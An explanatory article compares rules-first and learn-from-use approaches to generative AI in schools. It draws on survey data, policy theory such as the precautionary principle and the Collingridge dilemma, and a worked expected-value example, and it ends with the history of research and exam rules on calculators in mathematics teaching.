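# Rules First or Learning from Use: How Schools Introduce Disruptive Technologies, from Calculators to AI

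## What generative AI changed in schools, and two ways to respond

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in response to a request. The best-known examples are the chatbots ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, and Google's Gemini. A pupil can paste in an essay question, a page of algebra or a passage of French and get a finished answer within seconds. New York City Public Schools, the largest school system in the United States, warns families in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* that these systems can produce inaccurate or biased information, and that they make it easier for pupils to skip thinking they need to do themselves.

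Education authorities have responded to generative AI in two broad ways. Some restrict it until someone shows that it is safe and useful in classrooms. Others let pupils use it and adjust the rules as they see what happens. Schools faced the same choice over calculators, the internet and mobile phones, but had more time to decide.

### How it reached pupils first

Schools normally choose their technology. In a 2025 article in Kappan, an education magazine, Justin Reich, who directs the Teaching Systems Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the journalist Jesse Dukes described the ideal process: a committee compares products, a few classrooms try one, the district buys it, and teachers get training. Few purchases meet this ideal, but most follow some version of it. ChatGPT reached schools without any such process. Reich and Dukes call it an "arrival technology", meaning one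 that pupils, teachers and vendors bring into schools on their own.

Cost did not keep pupils from using generative AI. In autumn 2023, an Oregon teacher whom the Kappan article calls Ms. O'Neil returned from a two-year break and noticed that all her pupils had switched from Google to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. She eventually worked out that Bing let them use GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for free. Her school had given her no training or policy on AI, and no colleague had warned her.

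Pupils also did not need the school's equipment to use generative AI. When ChatGPT came out, the great majority of American secondary pupils had a phone or other mobile device whose connection the school did not control, usually alongside a school laptop. Laptops and phones had spread slowly enough for schools to plan for them, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in 60 days. TikTok took nine months to reach that number, and Instagram took two and a half years.

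Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, tested AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search page, and it completed every homework assignment the testers gave it. The organisation mentions the test in its survey *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), which also shows how little a school can do about home use. Of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 44% had run into a block on a school network or school device, and 59% of those, or about a quarter of all the users, had switched to a device of their own.

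### How many pupils and teachers use it

American schooling is called "K–12" because it runs from kindergarten, which children start at five, to grade 12. A pupil's usual age at the start of the school year is the grade plus five, so a sixth-grader is 11 and a ninth-grader, in the first year of high school, is 14. England's year numbers are one higher, so Year 10 matches grade 9.

In April and May 2026, 70% of the 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the Common Sense Media survey said they used AI for schoolwork. Other surveys found higher or lower shares, depending on when they were done, who was asked, and what the questions covered. Angelo (2026), in *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*, reported a Pew Research Center figure of 54% for autumn 2025. Schwartz and Diliberti (2026), in *More Students Use AI for Homework*, a study for the research organisation RAND, found that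 the share using it for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. Their sample included college students, but according to eSchool News (2026) most of the rise came from middle and high schools. Use is clearly increasing, though no single percentage is very reliable.

Outside the United States, the best source is PISA, the test that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, gives to 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that in the 2025 round, an average of 14% of pupils in member countries said they never or almost never used AI chatbots for the schoolwork tasks in the questionnaire. About one in five said they used them almost daily, so most pupils used them, but less often than that.

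Among the American users in the Common Sense Media survey, 25% said they sometimes use an AI answer as it stands, 31% rewrite the answer to sound like themselves, and 35% correct or improve it from what they know. Pupils could choose several uses, and 77% named at least one that involves no direct answer, such as brainstorming or checking finished work. For schoolwork, 68% of users turn to general chatbots like ChatGPT or Gemini and 14% to AI tutors built for learning, which matters for any school hoping to steer pupils towards an educational product.

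Teachers have also adopted AI quickly. RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* found that 18% of American teachers used AI for teaching in autumn 2023. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reported Gallup's finding that 59% of K–12 educators had used AI tools in the last year. The questions differed, so the two figures do not form a clean trend. A Center for Democracy & Technology survey, described in GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026), had already put the share at 85% for the 2024–25 school year.

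Schools have since adopted rules on AI, but unevenly. Education Week (2026) reported that nearly three-quarters of K–12 pupils in an early 2026 Gallup survey said their school had rules on AI, up from 51% a year before. Yet Constantin (2026), in *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*, cited Stanford University's AI Index as finding that half of American schools have no policy at all. The figures may differ because pupils count rules that their own teacher announced in class. Over a third of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey did not know or did not understand their school's rules.

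### Two approaches to one chatbot

Suppose the English teachers at an American high school want ninth-graders to get comments on their essay drafts from a chatbot, and the principal has to decide before September whether to allow it.

Under a **regulate-first approach**, the school restricts the technology until evidence or safeguards justify its use. A principal might block a chatbot and tell teachers not to set work that needs it until a trial in similar schools shows that pupils learn to write better with it, or the company signs an agreement on pupils' data. Anyone who wants the chatbot allowed has to make the case for it. This approach rests on the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay protection against it. Groups with different politics support the approach. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in Education*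 (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that safeguards often come too late when powerful technologies enter without clear limits. *Time for a Pause* (Williamson, Molnar and Boninger, 2024), written for the National Education Policy Center, a research centre concerned with the democratic governance of public schools, argues that AI in schools will do more harm than good without effective public oversight.

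Under a **feedback-loop approach**, the school allows use, measures the effects and changes the rules or the tool in response. The principal lets some classes use the chatbot for a term and examines what happens to their writing. Reich recommends something like this in an interview with Boryga (2025), *How to Make Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School*: short trials with selected pupils or teachers, and an open admission that the policy is an experiment. Reich thinks schools would have found it easier to ban smartphones later if they had admitted this when the phones first came in. A difficulty for this approach is the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects and hardest once they do.

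Both principals want evidence. They disagree about what the ninth-graders should be doing while it comes in.

### What a feedback loop needs

A feedback loop has four parts, and a school that lacks any one of them does not have a loop.

First, the school has to measure what it cares about, which here is how well pupils write. Ninth-graders write one essay in class without the chatbot in September and another in December, both in the classes that use it and in those that do not. Log-in counts would show only that pupils use the chatbot. Second, somebody has to read the results, for instance the head of English, with a date in January set aside for it. Third, the staff have to agree before the term starts what result would change the decision. They might decide to drop the chatbot if the classes using it improve less than the others by more than a set margin. Fourth, the principal has to be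 able to reverse the decision. That is possible if the contract runs out at Christmas and the teachers still have lessons that work without the software, but a principal who has signed for three years and rebuilt the course around the chatbot can do very little about the results.

The rule is easy to leave out, but a trial described by Brookings, a Washington research institute, shows why it is needed. Teachers using an AI tool reported saving an average of 1.8 hours a week on administrative work. In the same survey, 73.4% of them agreed that students could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it. Unless a school had set a threshold in advance, it could cite the hours saved to justify keeping the tool or the 73.4% to justify dropping it.

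**Unmonitored adoption** means allowing use without measuring its effects or planning to revise the approach. In the classroom it looks the same as a feedback loop, since pupils use the same chatbot either way. The difference is whether the school will learn from that use and act on what it learns. Much current buying seems to be unmonitored. According to Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, American districts are choosing AI tools with "almost no infrastructure to evaluate whether any of it is working".

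Restriction can also go unmonitored. If the principal blocks the chatbot and nobody says what evidence would justify lifting the block, or checks whether pupils are using it on their phones instead, the school learns as little as it would from allowing unmonitored use.

### The policy tools, from strictest to loosest

Neither approach dictates a single rule. Authorities have a range of tools, which the table applies to the same school.

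| Tool | What the school does about the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids pupils to use it, with no end date |
| Moratorium | Forbids it until a stated date or a planned review |
| Approval before use | Keeps it out until an official has checked it against set criteria |
| Age limit | Opens it only to pupils above a certain age or grade |
| Pilot | Lets a few classes use it, and observes the effects before deciding for the rest |
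| Guidance | Leaves it available and advises teachers and pupils on good use |
| Open access | Lets pupils use it as they see fit |

The order is rough, because an age limit of 16 is a ban for a ninth-grader and an approval process is only as strict as its criteria. Authorities also combine measures. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that New York City blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and had become more favorable to it by May. The city now uses several measures at once. For 2026–27, New York City Public Schools has a moratorium on AI that pupils use themselves, from its classes for two-year-olds up to grade 8. High schools may apply to join one of five pilots. Any tool that pupils use must first pass a review, which currently covers privacy and security but not whether the tool helps pupils learn. The city says it intends to add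 that.

A pilot can serve either approach. The school is still regulating first for pupils outside the pilot, while running a feedback loop for those inside it, provided the loop has all four parts. Guidance and open access become unmonitored adoption unless someone measures the effects.

### How researchers measure the effect on learning

The 2025 PISA results show why AI's effect on learning is hard to measure. Pupils who never or almost never used AI to draft writing assignments scored 509 in science, while those who did so daily or almost daily scored 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The 28-point gap remains after adjustment for family background. By the rule of thumb in the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, 20 points is roughly a year of learning. But pupils who were already struggling may rely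 on chatbots most. The OECD cautions that the gap does not necessarily mean AI lowered scores, and may reflect who uses AI and how they use it. Pupils who used it weekly "to help me learn" did about as well as non-users.

A **randomised controlled trial** deals with this by assigning people or schools to conditions by chance. If the principal draws lots to decide which ninth-grade classes get the chatbot, both groups should have similar numbers of keen and struggling pupils, and researchers can credit a later difference to the chatbot. With only four or five classes, the groups can still differ by chance, so serious trials include many schools. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that pays for such research, announced three trials in November 2026, to run in spring and summer 2027. In one, researchers will recruit up to 63 schools and compare Year 10 pupils who revise science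 with a standard chatbot, a chatbot in a guided mode meant to support learning, or no AI.

One to two weeks after the revision session, those pupils will sit an **unaided test**, a test without the tool. Essays written with a chatbot show what pupil and chatbot can do together, so researchers have to take the chatbot away to find out what the pupil has learned. They are testing a concern about **cognitive offloading**, which means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself.

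Trials use different tests with different marks, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. When scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils fall within one standard deviation of the middle. The **effect size** is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation:

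$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{average with the tool} - \text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

If the ninth-graders' December essays have a standard deviation of 15 marks, and the chatbot classes average 57 against 60 in the others, the effect size is −3/15, or −0.2. An average pupil from the chatbot classes would then rank about 42nd from the bottom among 100 pupils from the other classes, instead of 50th. The OECD originally set the PISA scale so that one standard deviation was 100 points, so its rule of thumb for a year of learning, about 20 points, is also about 0.2 standard deviations.

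## The case for rules first and the case for learning from use

The arguments for both approaches are older than ChatGPT and were mostly about pollution, nuclear power and cars. They need adapting for schools, because pupils rarely choose the software their school uses and go through each grade only once.

### The precautionary principle

The *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains the best-known wording of the precautionary principle. It covers only cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. The case for the principle is that some damage can't be reversed and proof of harm often arrives after the harm does, so a government that always waits for proof will sometimes act too late.

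The Rio wording doesn't specify who has to produce the evidence. In 1998 a meeting of scientists and environmentalists agreed on a stricter version, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity and covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, irreversible or not. The participants also wanted an open, democratic process that involves the people affected and considers every alternative, including no action.

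The difference matters to a principal deciding whether ninth-graders may use a chatbot on their essays. The Rio wording lets the principal ban it even though nobody has proved that it weakens their writing, while the Wingspread wording requires a ban until the company or the English teachers show that it does not.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) called the weaker wording unobjectionable but argued that the stricter one "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because restrictions carry risks too. Requiring long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but leaves other patients without drugs that would have helped them. A ban on nuclear power may leave a country burning more coal, so a rule against every step that might do harm would also forbid the ban. In a scholarly version of the argument, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*,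 Sunstein (2003) concluded that the strict principle "leads in no direction at all".

Schools can run into the same problems. If the principal blocks the chatbot, a ninth-grader whose parents cannot help with essays may get no comments on a draft. Other pupils will keep using it on their phones, where no teacher can see.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable because people look at one risk at a time, and because they mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. If so, parents will notice a writing skill that AI has eroded sooner than one their children never got the chance to build.

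Defenders of precaution answer that officials are short-sighted, and that a rule favouring caution makes them attend to harms that will appear only years later. Schools do seem prone to short-sightedness, since a principal sees this term's marks but not whether former pupils can write a report at 25. Sunstein partly accepts the argument, but replies that officials can neglect benefits just as easily.

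The objection defeats the Wingspread wording if a school applies that wording to everything, because the school would also have to prove that its present way of teaching essays does no harm. It doesn't defeat the Rio wording, but that wording only permits the principal to act and doesn't help the principal choose how. To choose, the principal has to estimate what good and harm the chatbot might do, and how likely each outcome is.

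### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, set out the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but so many other things depend on the car that change is slow and expensive.

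Supporters of rules first argue that authorities should act early, even on weak evidence. They can point to phones, which schools tolerated for years before restricting them. Chatbots could become similarly entrenched once teachers have rewritten their courses around them and discarded the lessons that worked without them.

Although his dilemma serves as an argument for early restriction, Collingridge himself favored something much closer to a feedback loop. He thought that predicting the effects of a new technology was hopeless, which would make early restriction guesswork too. He advised preferring "corrigible" decisions, where people discover mistakes quickly and both finding and fixing them cost little. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, also highlight his advice to keep several options open and to rely on many small units instead of a few large ones. For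 a school, this might mean one-year contracts with two suppliers and a set of lessons that need neither.

Croy points out that somebody must pay for the monitoring and spare lesson plans that corrigibility requires, and at the start nobody knows whether the mistakes will be bad enough to justify the expense. Croy argues that a school that knew nothing about the likely outcomes would have no more reason to choose the corrigible option than to pick one at random. But schools seldom know so little. By 1996 they had decades of experience with educational television, radio and teaching programs, which had often disappointed and had threatened some of the things that educators value. Croy thought this was enough to justify introducing new systems slowly and monitoring them from the start, for their effects on cooperation, privacy and equal opportunity as well as on results.

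The systems Croy had in mind were already a form of AI. Some programs of the time took over decisions from teachers, such as how to judge a pupil's work, while others gave teachers information and let them decide. Croy expected the advisory programs to be easier to correct, because a teacher who stays in charge can adapt to unexpected events.

### Consent and lost schooling

Adults can choose whether to try a chatbot, but children have to attend school, and the school may require them to use its software. The Heritage Foundation therefore wants schools to get parents' consent before making sweeping changes to the technology their children use, and to let parents opt out. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act already requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which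 enforces the act, has said that schools can consent in the parents' place if the data is used only for an educational purpose. Heritage argues that nothing in the text of the act supports that reading.

The consent argument does not justify keeping AI out altogether. Schools choose textbooks and teaching methods without asking each family, and pupils denied a useful tool have not consented to that either. The argument is stronger on data, because a school that ends a contract may be unable to recover what the company has already collected. According to Brookings' *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach* (2026), Utah checked its educational software against pupils' privacy agreements before it restricted AI and found that half the tools did not comply.

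Lost schooling is also hard to make up. Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world* (2026) warns that poor use of AI may undermine capacities that children develop from birth into early adulthood, including self-control, working memory and selective attention. Schools don't repeat a year for everyone when software turns out badly, so a ninth-grader who lets a chatbot do the drafting all year still moves up to tenth grade, where teachers assume that pupils can draft.

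But Brookings also says that teaching and practice improve these capacities, so a pupil can presumably make up some of the loss. A year without a tool that would have helped is just as hard to make up. The strength of the argument depends on how large the harm is and how long it lasts, which researchers can find out only by testing pupils again much later.

### Learning by trial and error

Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the demand that nobody try a technology without a guarantee against mistakes. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist*, he argued that people learn by making errors and correcting them, so anyone who has to know the outcome in advance can never do anything new. He added that doing nothing also has risks, and that research can't replace experience because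 the list of things that might go wrong is endless and only a few of them ever do.

Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, or preventing dangers, from resilience, the capacity to recover from them, and wanted a balance of the two. Nine years later, in *Searching for Safety*, he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but argued that resilience is usually the better strategy. In schools, the argument for resilience starts from the pupils who already leave unable to write well, since keeping chatbots out does nothing to help them.

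The argument works best when trials are small and numerous. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a magazine review of the book, explains that resilience comes from very large numbers of people trying small things, some of which go badly. Wildavsky's letter also favors spreading risks. He defended nuclear power as one energy source among several, and would have wanted to limit it if it had been about to dominate the industry. Ten schools trying different tools would fit his reasoning better than a district giving every pupil the same chatbot on the same day, which concentrates the risk in one very large trial.

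It also matters who is harmed by the errors. Wildavsky granted that pioneers suffer from the unreliability of early models. Engineers and investors accept that risk for a chance of gain, but the first ninth-graders to use a chatbot would not have chosen it, and the students a year below them would benefit from what the school learned.

Learning from use also requires somebody to notice the errors. That can be harder in a school than in a nuclear reactor, where alarms signal overheating, because a pupil who has stopped learning to write may hand in essays that look better than before.

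### Permission by default

*Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) turned Wildavsky's reasoning into a general rule for policy. Adam Thierer wrote it at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. He argues that a government that plans around worst cases also prevents the best ones, and that people usually adapt to new technology through new habits and social pressure. He concludes that governments should allow innovation by default and, reversing the Wingspread burden of proof, require anyone who wants to restrict it to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

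Thierer's main evidence is the internet. Its rules banned commercial use until 1989, and the people who made them probably could not imagine what they were preventing. People could see what the ban had prevented only after the network opened to business in the early 1990s and online shops, search engines and much else followed.

That is a real loss, and pupils suffer something like it when their school blocks a good tutor for five years. But the internet's customers could leave a bad service, and a company that lost enough of them closed. Pupils cannot change the school's chatbot, and they may like it more because it does their work for them. Thierer would deal with problems later, "if they develop at all", but when a school allows a technology by default, nobody monitors its adoption unless somebody adds tests that pupils take without it.

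### OpenAI's feedback loop

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a version of the argument for learning from use in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). The document is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, but the reasoning also covers the weaker systems that come first. OpenAI argued that planning in advance is difficult because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, and that people need to experience a system to understand its good and bad sides. In its view, it is therefore safer to release weaker systems and adjust while the stakes are fairly low than to meet a powerful one suddenly. OpenAI concluded that the best method is "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

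OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of release shifted. It supported independent audits before new releases, but it did not say how large a shift would trigger the change, and a feedback loop needs such a threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a blogger's reply, compares the promise to an imaginary statement from ExxonMobil that it will do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

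People can disagree about whether a past decision was cautious or iterative. In 2019 OpenAI published only a smaller version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company later called this "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the gradual release of GPT-2 had already been iterative, and that many safety experts had welcomed it given what they knew then.

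The larger problem for schools is that OpenAI can change ChatGPT in response to how people use it, but cannot see whether a ninth-grader can write an essay unaided in December. A school that relies on the company's adjustments still needs its own way to measure what students learn and respond to the results.

### Planned adaptation

Planned adaptation is a method between strict rules and open permission. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for examples of it in American government. They counted a programme if the agency had committed beforehand to re-examining a rule and also worked systematically to produce new evidence for that review. Five of 32 initiatives to review regulations qualified.

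Some agencies changed or dropped rules without finding out what the rules had done. The federal road safety agency published a series of studies on its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule. Six other initiatives had promised reviews every two, three or five years, but McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any of these reviews had taken place. The "planned review" at the end of a school moratorium could just as easily be skipped or have no effect on the rules.

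The most developed success is in regulating air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on six pollutants every five years. The agency's researchers summarise the science on a pollutant, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider changing the limit. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme on airborne particles to inform the coming reviews. When studies showed that the smallest particles had the strongest link to illness, the agency stopped limiting all suspended particles together and set limits for those under 10 micrometres, and later under 2.5. The agency often missed the five-year deadline, but having the deadline in law gave opponents much stronger grounds to sue, and several reviews began only after they did.

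Regulators elsewhere have taken an interest in adaptive risk regulation. The International Risk Governance Council's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records the council's 2016 conference on the method, which included sessions on self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

Brookings' *Making AI work for schools* proposes something similar for AI tools. A tool would first spend a semester in a few low-stakes classrooms, under an independent evaluator. If it met learning and fairness targets the district had registered in advance, about 5% of pupils would use it the next semester, again with an outside review. The whole district would adopt it only after two good evaluations. Payments to the company would depend on documented results at each stage.

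The process takes about 30 months. That is quick compared with air pollution rules, but a pupil who entered ninth grade when it began would be in the spring of eleventh grade when it ended. The company may also have replaced the underlying model by then, so the district would have to decide whether the old evaluations still count.

### The school debate of 2026

By 2026 American educators were having this argument about AI that students use themselves. Brookings concluded from a year-long study that the risks to students overshadow the benefits on the current course, but that it is not too late to change it. In September it supported the new restrictions in several states and cities, adopting a district leader's phrase, "slow down to go fast".

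The Brookings commentary distinguishes "narrow" AI, which works from vetted content as part of good teaching, from "wide" use of general-purpose chatbots. It describes meaningful benefits from narrow AI but raises the concern that pupils use general chatbots to avoid effortful thinking. It also argues for delay on political grounds, because 83% of parents believe children need to learn to think critically without relying on AI, and policies seldom succeed when schools and families disagree.

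An opinion piece from The Learning Counsel, a publisher on education technology, opposes restricting pupils' use of AI because AI will not be optional in the world they enter. It argues that restrictions will leave pupils less prepared for college and work, and will delay reforms that schools need anyway because much of what they teach is becoming automated. The piece also questions why schools should shield pupils from AI if it is valuable enough for teachers.

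Brookings answers that pupils must learn to think before they use tools that think for them. On this view, it makes sense to treat teachers and pupils differently. A teacher who asks a chatbot to draft a worksheet already knows the subject, whereas a pupil writes an essay for practice. Restrictions can also have exceptions, as in Utah and New York City, which both exempt computer science courses, vocational programmes, support for multilingual pupils and assistive technology for those with learning differences. Heritage goes further and would teach pupils how AI works in separate courses, but not use AI to teach other subjects.

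Neither side has shown how restricting AI in school affects pupils' later careers. The Learning Counsel cites no evidence that people who start using AI at 14 do better at work than people who start at 18, and such evidence would take years to collect. A school ban also does not keep teenagers away from AI, because most of them can and do use it at home. A restrictive school mainly withholds guidance on using AI well. Home use is a problem for Brookings too, because most pupils who use AI for schoolwork turn to general chatbots, and a slowdown in classrooms does not change their use at home.

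### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows when each policy does best. A district is considering a tool for the next five years. The tool is equally likely to add 10 points a year to each pupil's learning or to take away 20. Nobody knows which, but measuring its effects for one year of use will show which. The district can withdraw the tool after that year, and pupils keep whatever they have gained or lost.

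If everyone uses the tool from the start and the district measures the results, a good tool yields 10 points in each of five years, or 50. A bad one costs 20 points in the first year, after which the district withdraws it. The average of the two outcomes is the expected score per pupil:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(5 \times 10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-20) = 15$$

In a pilot, only 5% of pupils use the tool in the first year. Averaged over all pupils, that year brings a gain of 0.5 or a loss of 1. Everyone then gets a good tool for the remaining four years, and nobody gets a bad one:

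$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 4 \times 10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 19.75$$

| Policy | If the tool helps | If it harms | Expected score at even odds | Expected score at a 90% chance of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never use it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full use, measured, with power to withdraw | +50 | −20 | +15 | +43 |
| 5% pilot, then a decision | +40.5 | −1 | +19.75 | +36.35 |
| Full use, unmeasured or impossible to withdraw | +50 | −100 | −25 | +35 |

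At even odds of benefit or harm, the pilot has the best expected score. Full use without measurement scores −25, much worse than never using the tool. A district that measures but cannot withdraw the tool gets the same score, because measuring the damage does not stop it. At a 90% chance of benefit, full use with measurement scores best, because waiting a year loses more benefit than it prevents in harm. Compared with full measured use, the pilot scores 9.5 points lower if the tool is good and 19 points higher if it is bad, so the two policies have equal expected scores when the chance of benefit is two-thirds.

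A permanent ban is hard to justify on these numbers. Even if the tool had only a one in twenty chance of helping, a pilot would score slightly above zero because it exposes so few pupils to the risk.

The example leaves out one weakness of full measured use. If every pupil has the tool, the district has no similar pupils without it and would have to compare results with earlier years or other districts. A pilot with 5% of pupils leaves the other 95% for comparison, although in a small school that 5% may be too few to show anything.

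The ranking also depends on harm appearing within a year. Suppose a bad tool still does 20 points of harm a year, but its results look like a good tool's until the end of the third year. Pupils might do well on short tests while failing to learn how to plan a long argument, which no teacher asks of them until later. At even odds, full measured use now scores −5, because a bad tool does three years of damage before the district withdraws it. The district finds nothing wrong in the one-year pilot and gives the tool to everyone, so the pilot's score falls from 19.75 to −0.25. Both options are now worse than never using the tool, which scores 0.

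A three-year pilot would score +9.25, because only 5% of pupils would bear the harm while it stayed hidden. But the district would have to guess beforehand that three years was long enough. If the harm took five years to show, full use with measurement would score −25, the same as full use without it.

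## Calculators: decades of studies and changing exam rules

Pupils had pocket calculators before schools had decided what to do about them, much as happened with chatbots almost fifty years later. The first models went on sale in Japan in 1970, and early ones cost hundreds of dollars. By 1976 the cheapest cost $8, as the historian Bronwen Everill (2025) recounts in *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*. That year an administrator in the Princeton school district said the danger might be that schools would avoid the question, since children had calculators anyway.

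A few authorities ran trials. Fielker's *Calculators in the Classroom* (1977) reports that the Inner London Education Authority bought 200 simple calculators in 1975 for a year's experiment in schools. Elsewhere, many schools simply bought class sets once the price fell below $20, according to *Survey of the Use of Hand Held Calculators in Mathematics Classes* (1977), a report on British Columbia's mathematics teachers.

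### Early objections

*Computational Skill Is Passe* (1974), published in the American journal The Mathematics Teacher, reports how a sample of teachers, mathematicians and laypeople responded to seven propositions from the journal's editors. Most (72%) disagreed that every seventh-grader should get a calculator to keep throughout secondary school. Some objected to the cost of replacing lost and stolen machines. Others thought pupils would come to depend on calculators or that their minds would get lazy. One respondent wanted to wait until pupils could compute well without a calculator. Another pointed out that nobody carries a pocket calculator all the time. That objection was reasonable until people had phones.

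Yet 96% agreed that calculators would let classes work on more realistic problems and so motivate pupils. The editors called the sample preliminary and did not report its size, so the percentages are only a rough guide to opinion. The comments are more useful because they show that respondents disagreed about facts. Of those who answered, 61% thought weak arithmetic seriously held pupils back from learning mathematical theory and its uses. Others had seen slower pupils master difficult ideas once they had a calculator to do the sums.

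Teachers were more willing to let older pupils use calculators. In a small Canadian survey, *The Use of the Mini Calculator in the Classroom* (1977), 69% of teachers would have allowed calculators in public exams in grade 11. About three-quarters of those who named a starting grade for calculator use chose grades 9 to 11, and only 9% chose grades 4 to 6.

### Official support and a political quarrel

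The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main American association of mathematics teachers, said in its *Agenda for Action* of April 1980 that mathematics programmes must take full advantage of calculators and computers "at all grade levels" (quoted in *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet*, 1985).

Research at the time only partly supported this. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, published the same year, reviewed 34 studies. In a typical study, one or more classes used calculators in mathematics lessons while others did not, and researchers tested both groups before and after. Pupils who had used calculators did better at computation, especially if they could also use them in the final test, but there was very little sign that they understood the concepts better.

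In England, a government committee led by Wilfred Cockcroft took a more careful position in its 1982 report, *Mathematics Counts*. The committee found no evidence in the research that calculators harmed pupils' basic arithmetic, and wanted all secondary pupils to learn to use them because adults did so at work and at home. For primary schools, it admitted there was little evidence on how far calculators should replace pencil and paper.

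In April 1986 the textbook author John Saxon led a protest of mathematics teachers outside the NCTM conference in Washington. According to Mathematical Mysteries' *History*, they feared that children would become "calcuholics", and some carried signs reading "Turn off until upper grades". The quarrel became part of the American "math wars", in which Republicans tended to demand a return to basics while Democrats favoured reform. Everill describes how anecdotes about parents teaching multiplication tables at home got more attention than sensible explanations that schools still taught the tables.

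NCTM went further in its 1989 *Standards*, which called for all pupils to have calculators at all times, from kindergarten on. Everill quotes the document's argument that businesses no longer wanted workers with "'shopkeeper' arithmetic skills". That may well have been true, but it doesn't help decide at what age children should start using calculators. By then there was already published evidence that age mattered.

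### What the studies found

The evidence came from a 1986 meta-analysis by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart, which pooled the results of 79 studies from 1969 to 1983. Aimee Ellington published another in 2003, with 54 studies. Most of the studies were American. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), a review for the Education Endowment Foundation, compares the two meta-analyses. The table gives their effect sizes, where a positive number means that pupils taught with calculators did better than those taught without them.

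| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, no calculator in the test | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, calculator allowed in the test | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Problem-solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 | +0.20 |

The first row answers the most common objection of the 1970s. Pupils who had learned with calculators could still calculate about as well as the others when researchers took the calculators away. An average pupil from the calculator classes would rank about 55th from the bottom among 100 pupils from the other classes by Hembree and Dessart's figure, and 49th by Ellington's. Hodgen and colleagues put more weight on Ellington, partly because calculators and pupils' familiarity with them had changed so much since 1983.

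The gains were much larger when pupils kept the calculator for the test. By Hembree and Dessart's figure, the average pupil would then rank at about the 74th percentile. But because the calculator helped pupils during the test, their scores are a poor guide to what they had learned.

Hembree and Dessart found one exception to the reassuring average. In grade 4, at about age nine, pupils who had used calculators did worse in tests without them, with an effect size of −0.15. At that size, the average calculator user would score higher than about 44% of pupils who had not used them. The figure comes from only seven studies, but chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. For low-attaining pupils the effect was −0.11, which could easily have been chance. Perhaps nine-year-olds were affected more because they were still learning to multiply and divide on paper, which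 a calculator does for them. Hembree and Dessart concluded that calculators were generally beneficial but might not suit every time, place and subject.

Later comparisons also suggest that age matters. Jeremy Hodgen analysed 2007 results from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. In Year 5, when pupils are nine or ten, countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use scored lower than countries that restricted or banned it, but in Year 9 they scored higher than countries with a ban. Countries differ in too many other ways for this to prove much. But a long-running study of English primary schools also linked lower attainment to using calculators on most days, as well as to hardly ever using them.

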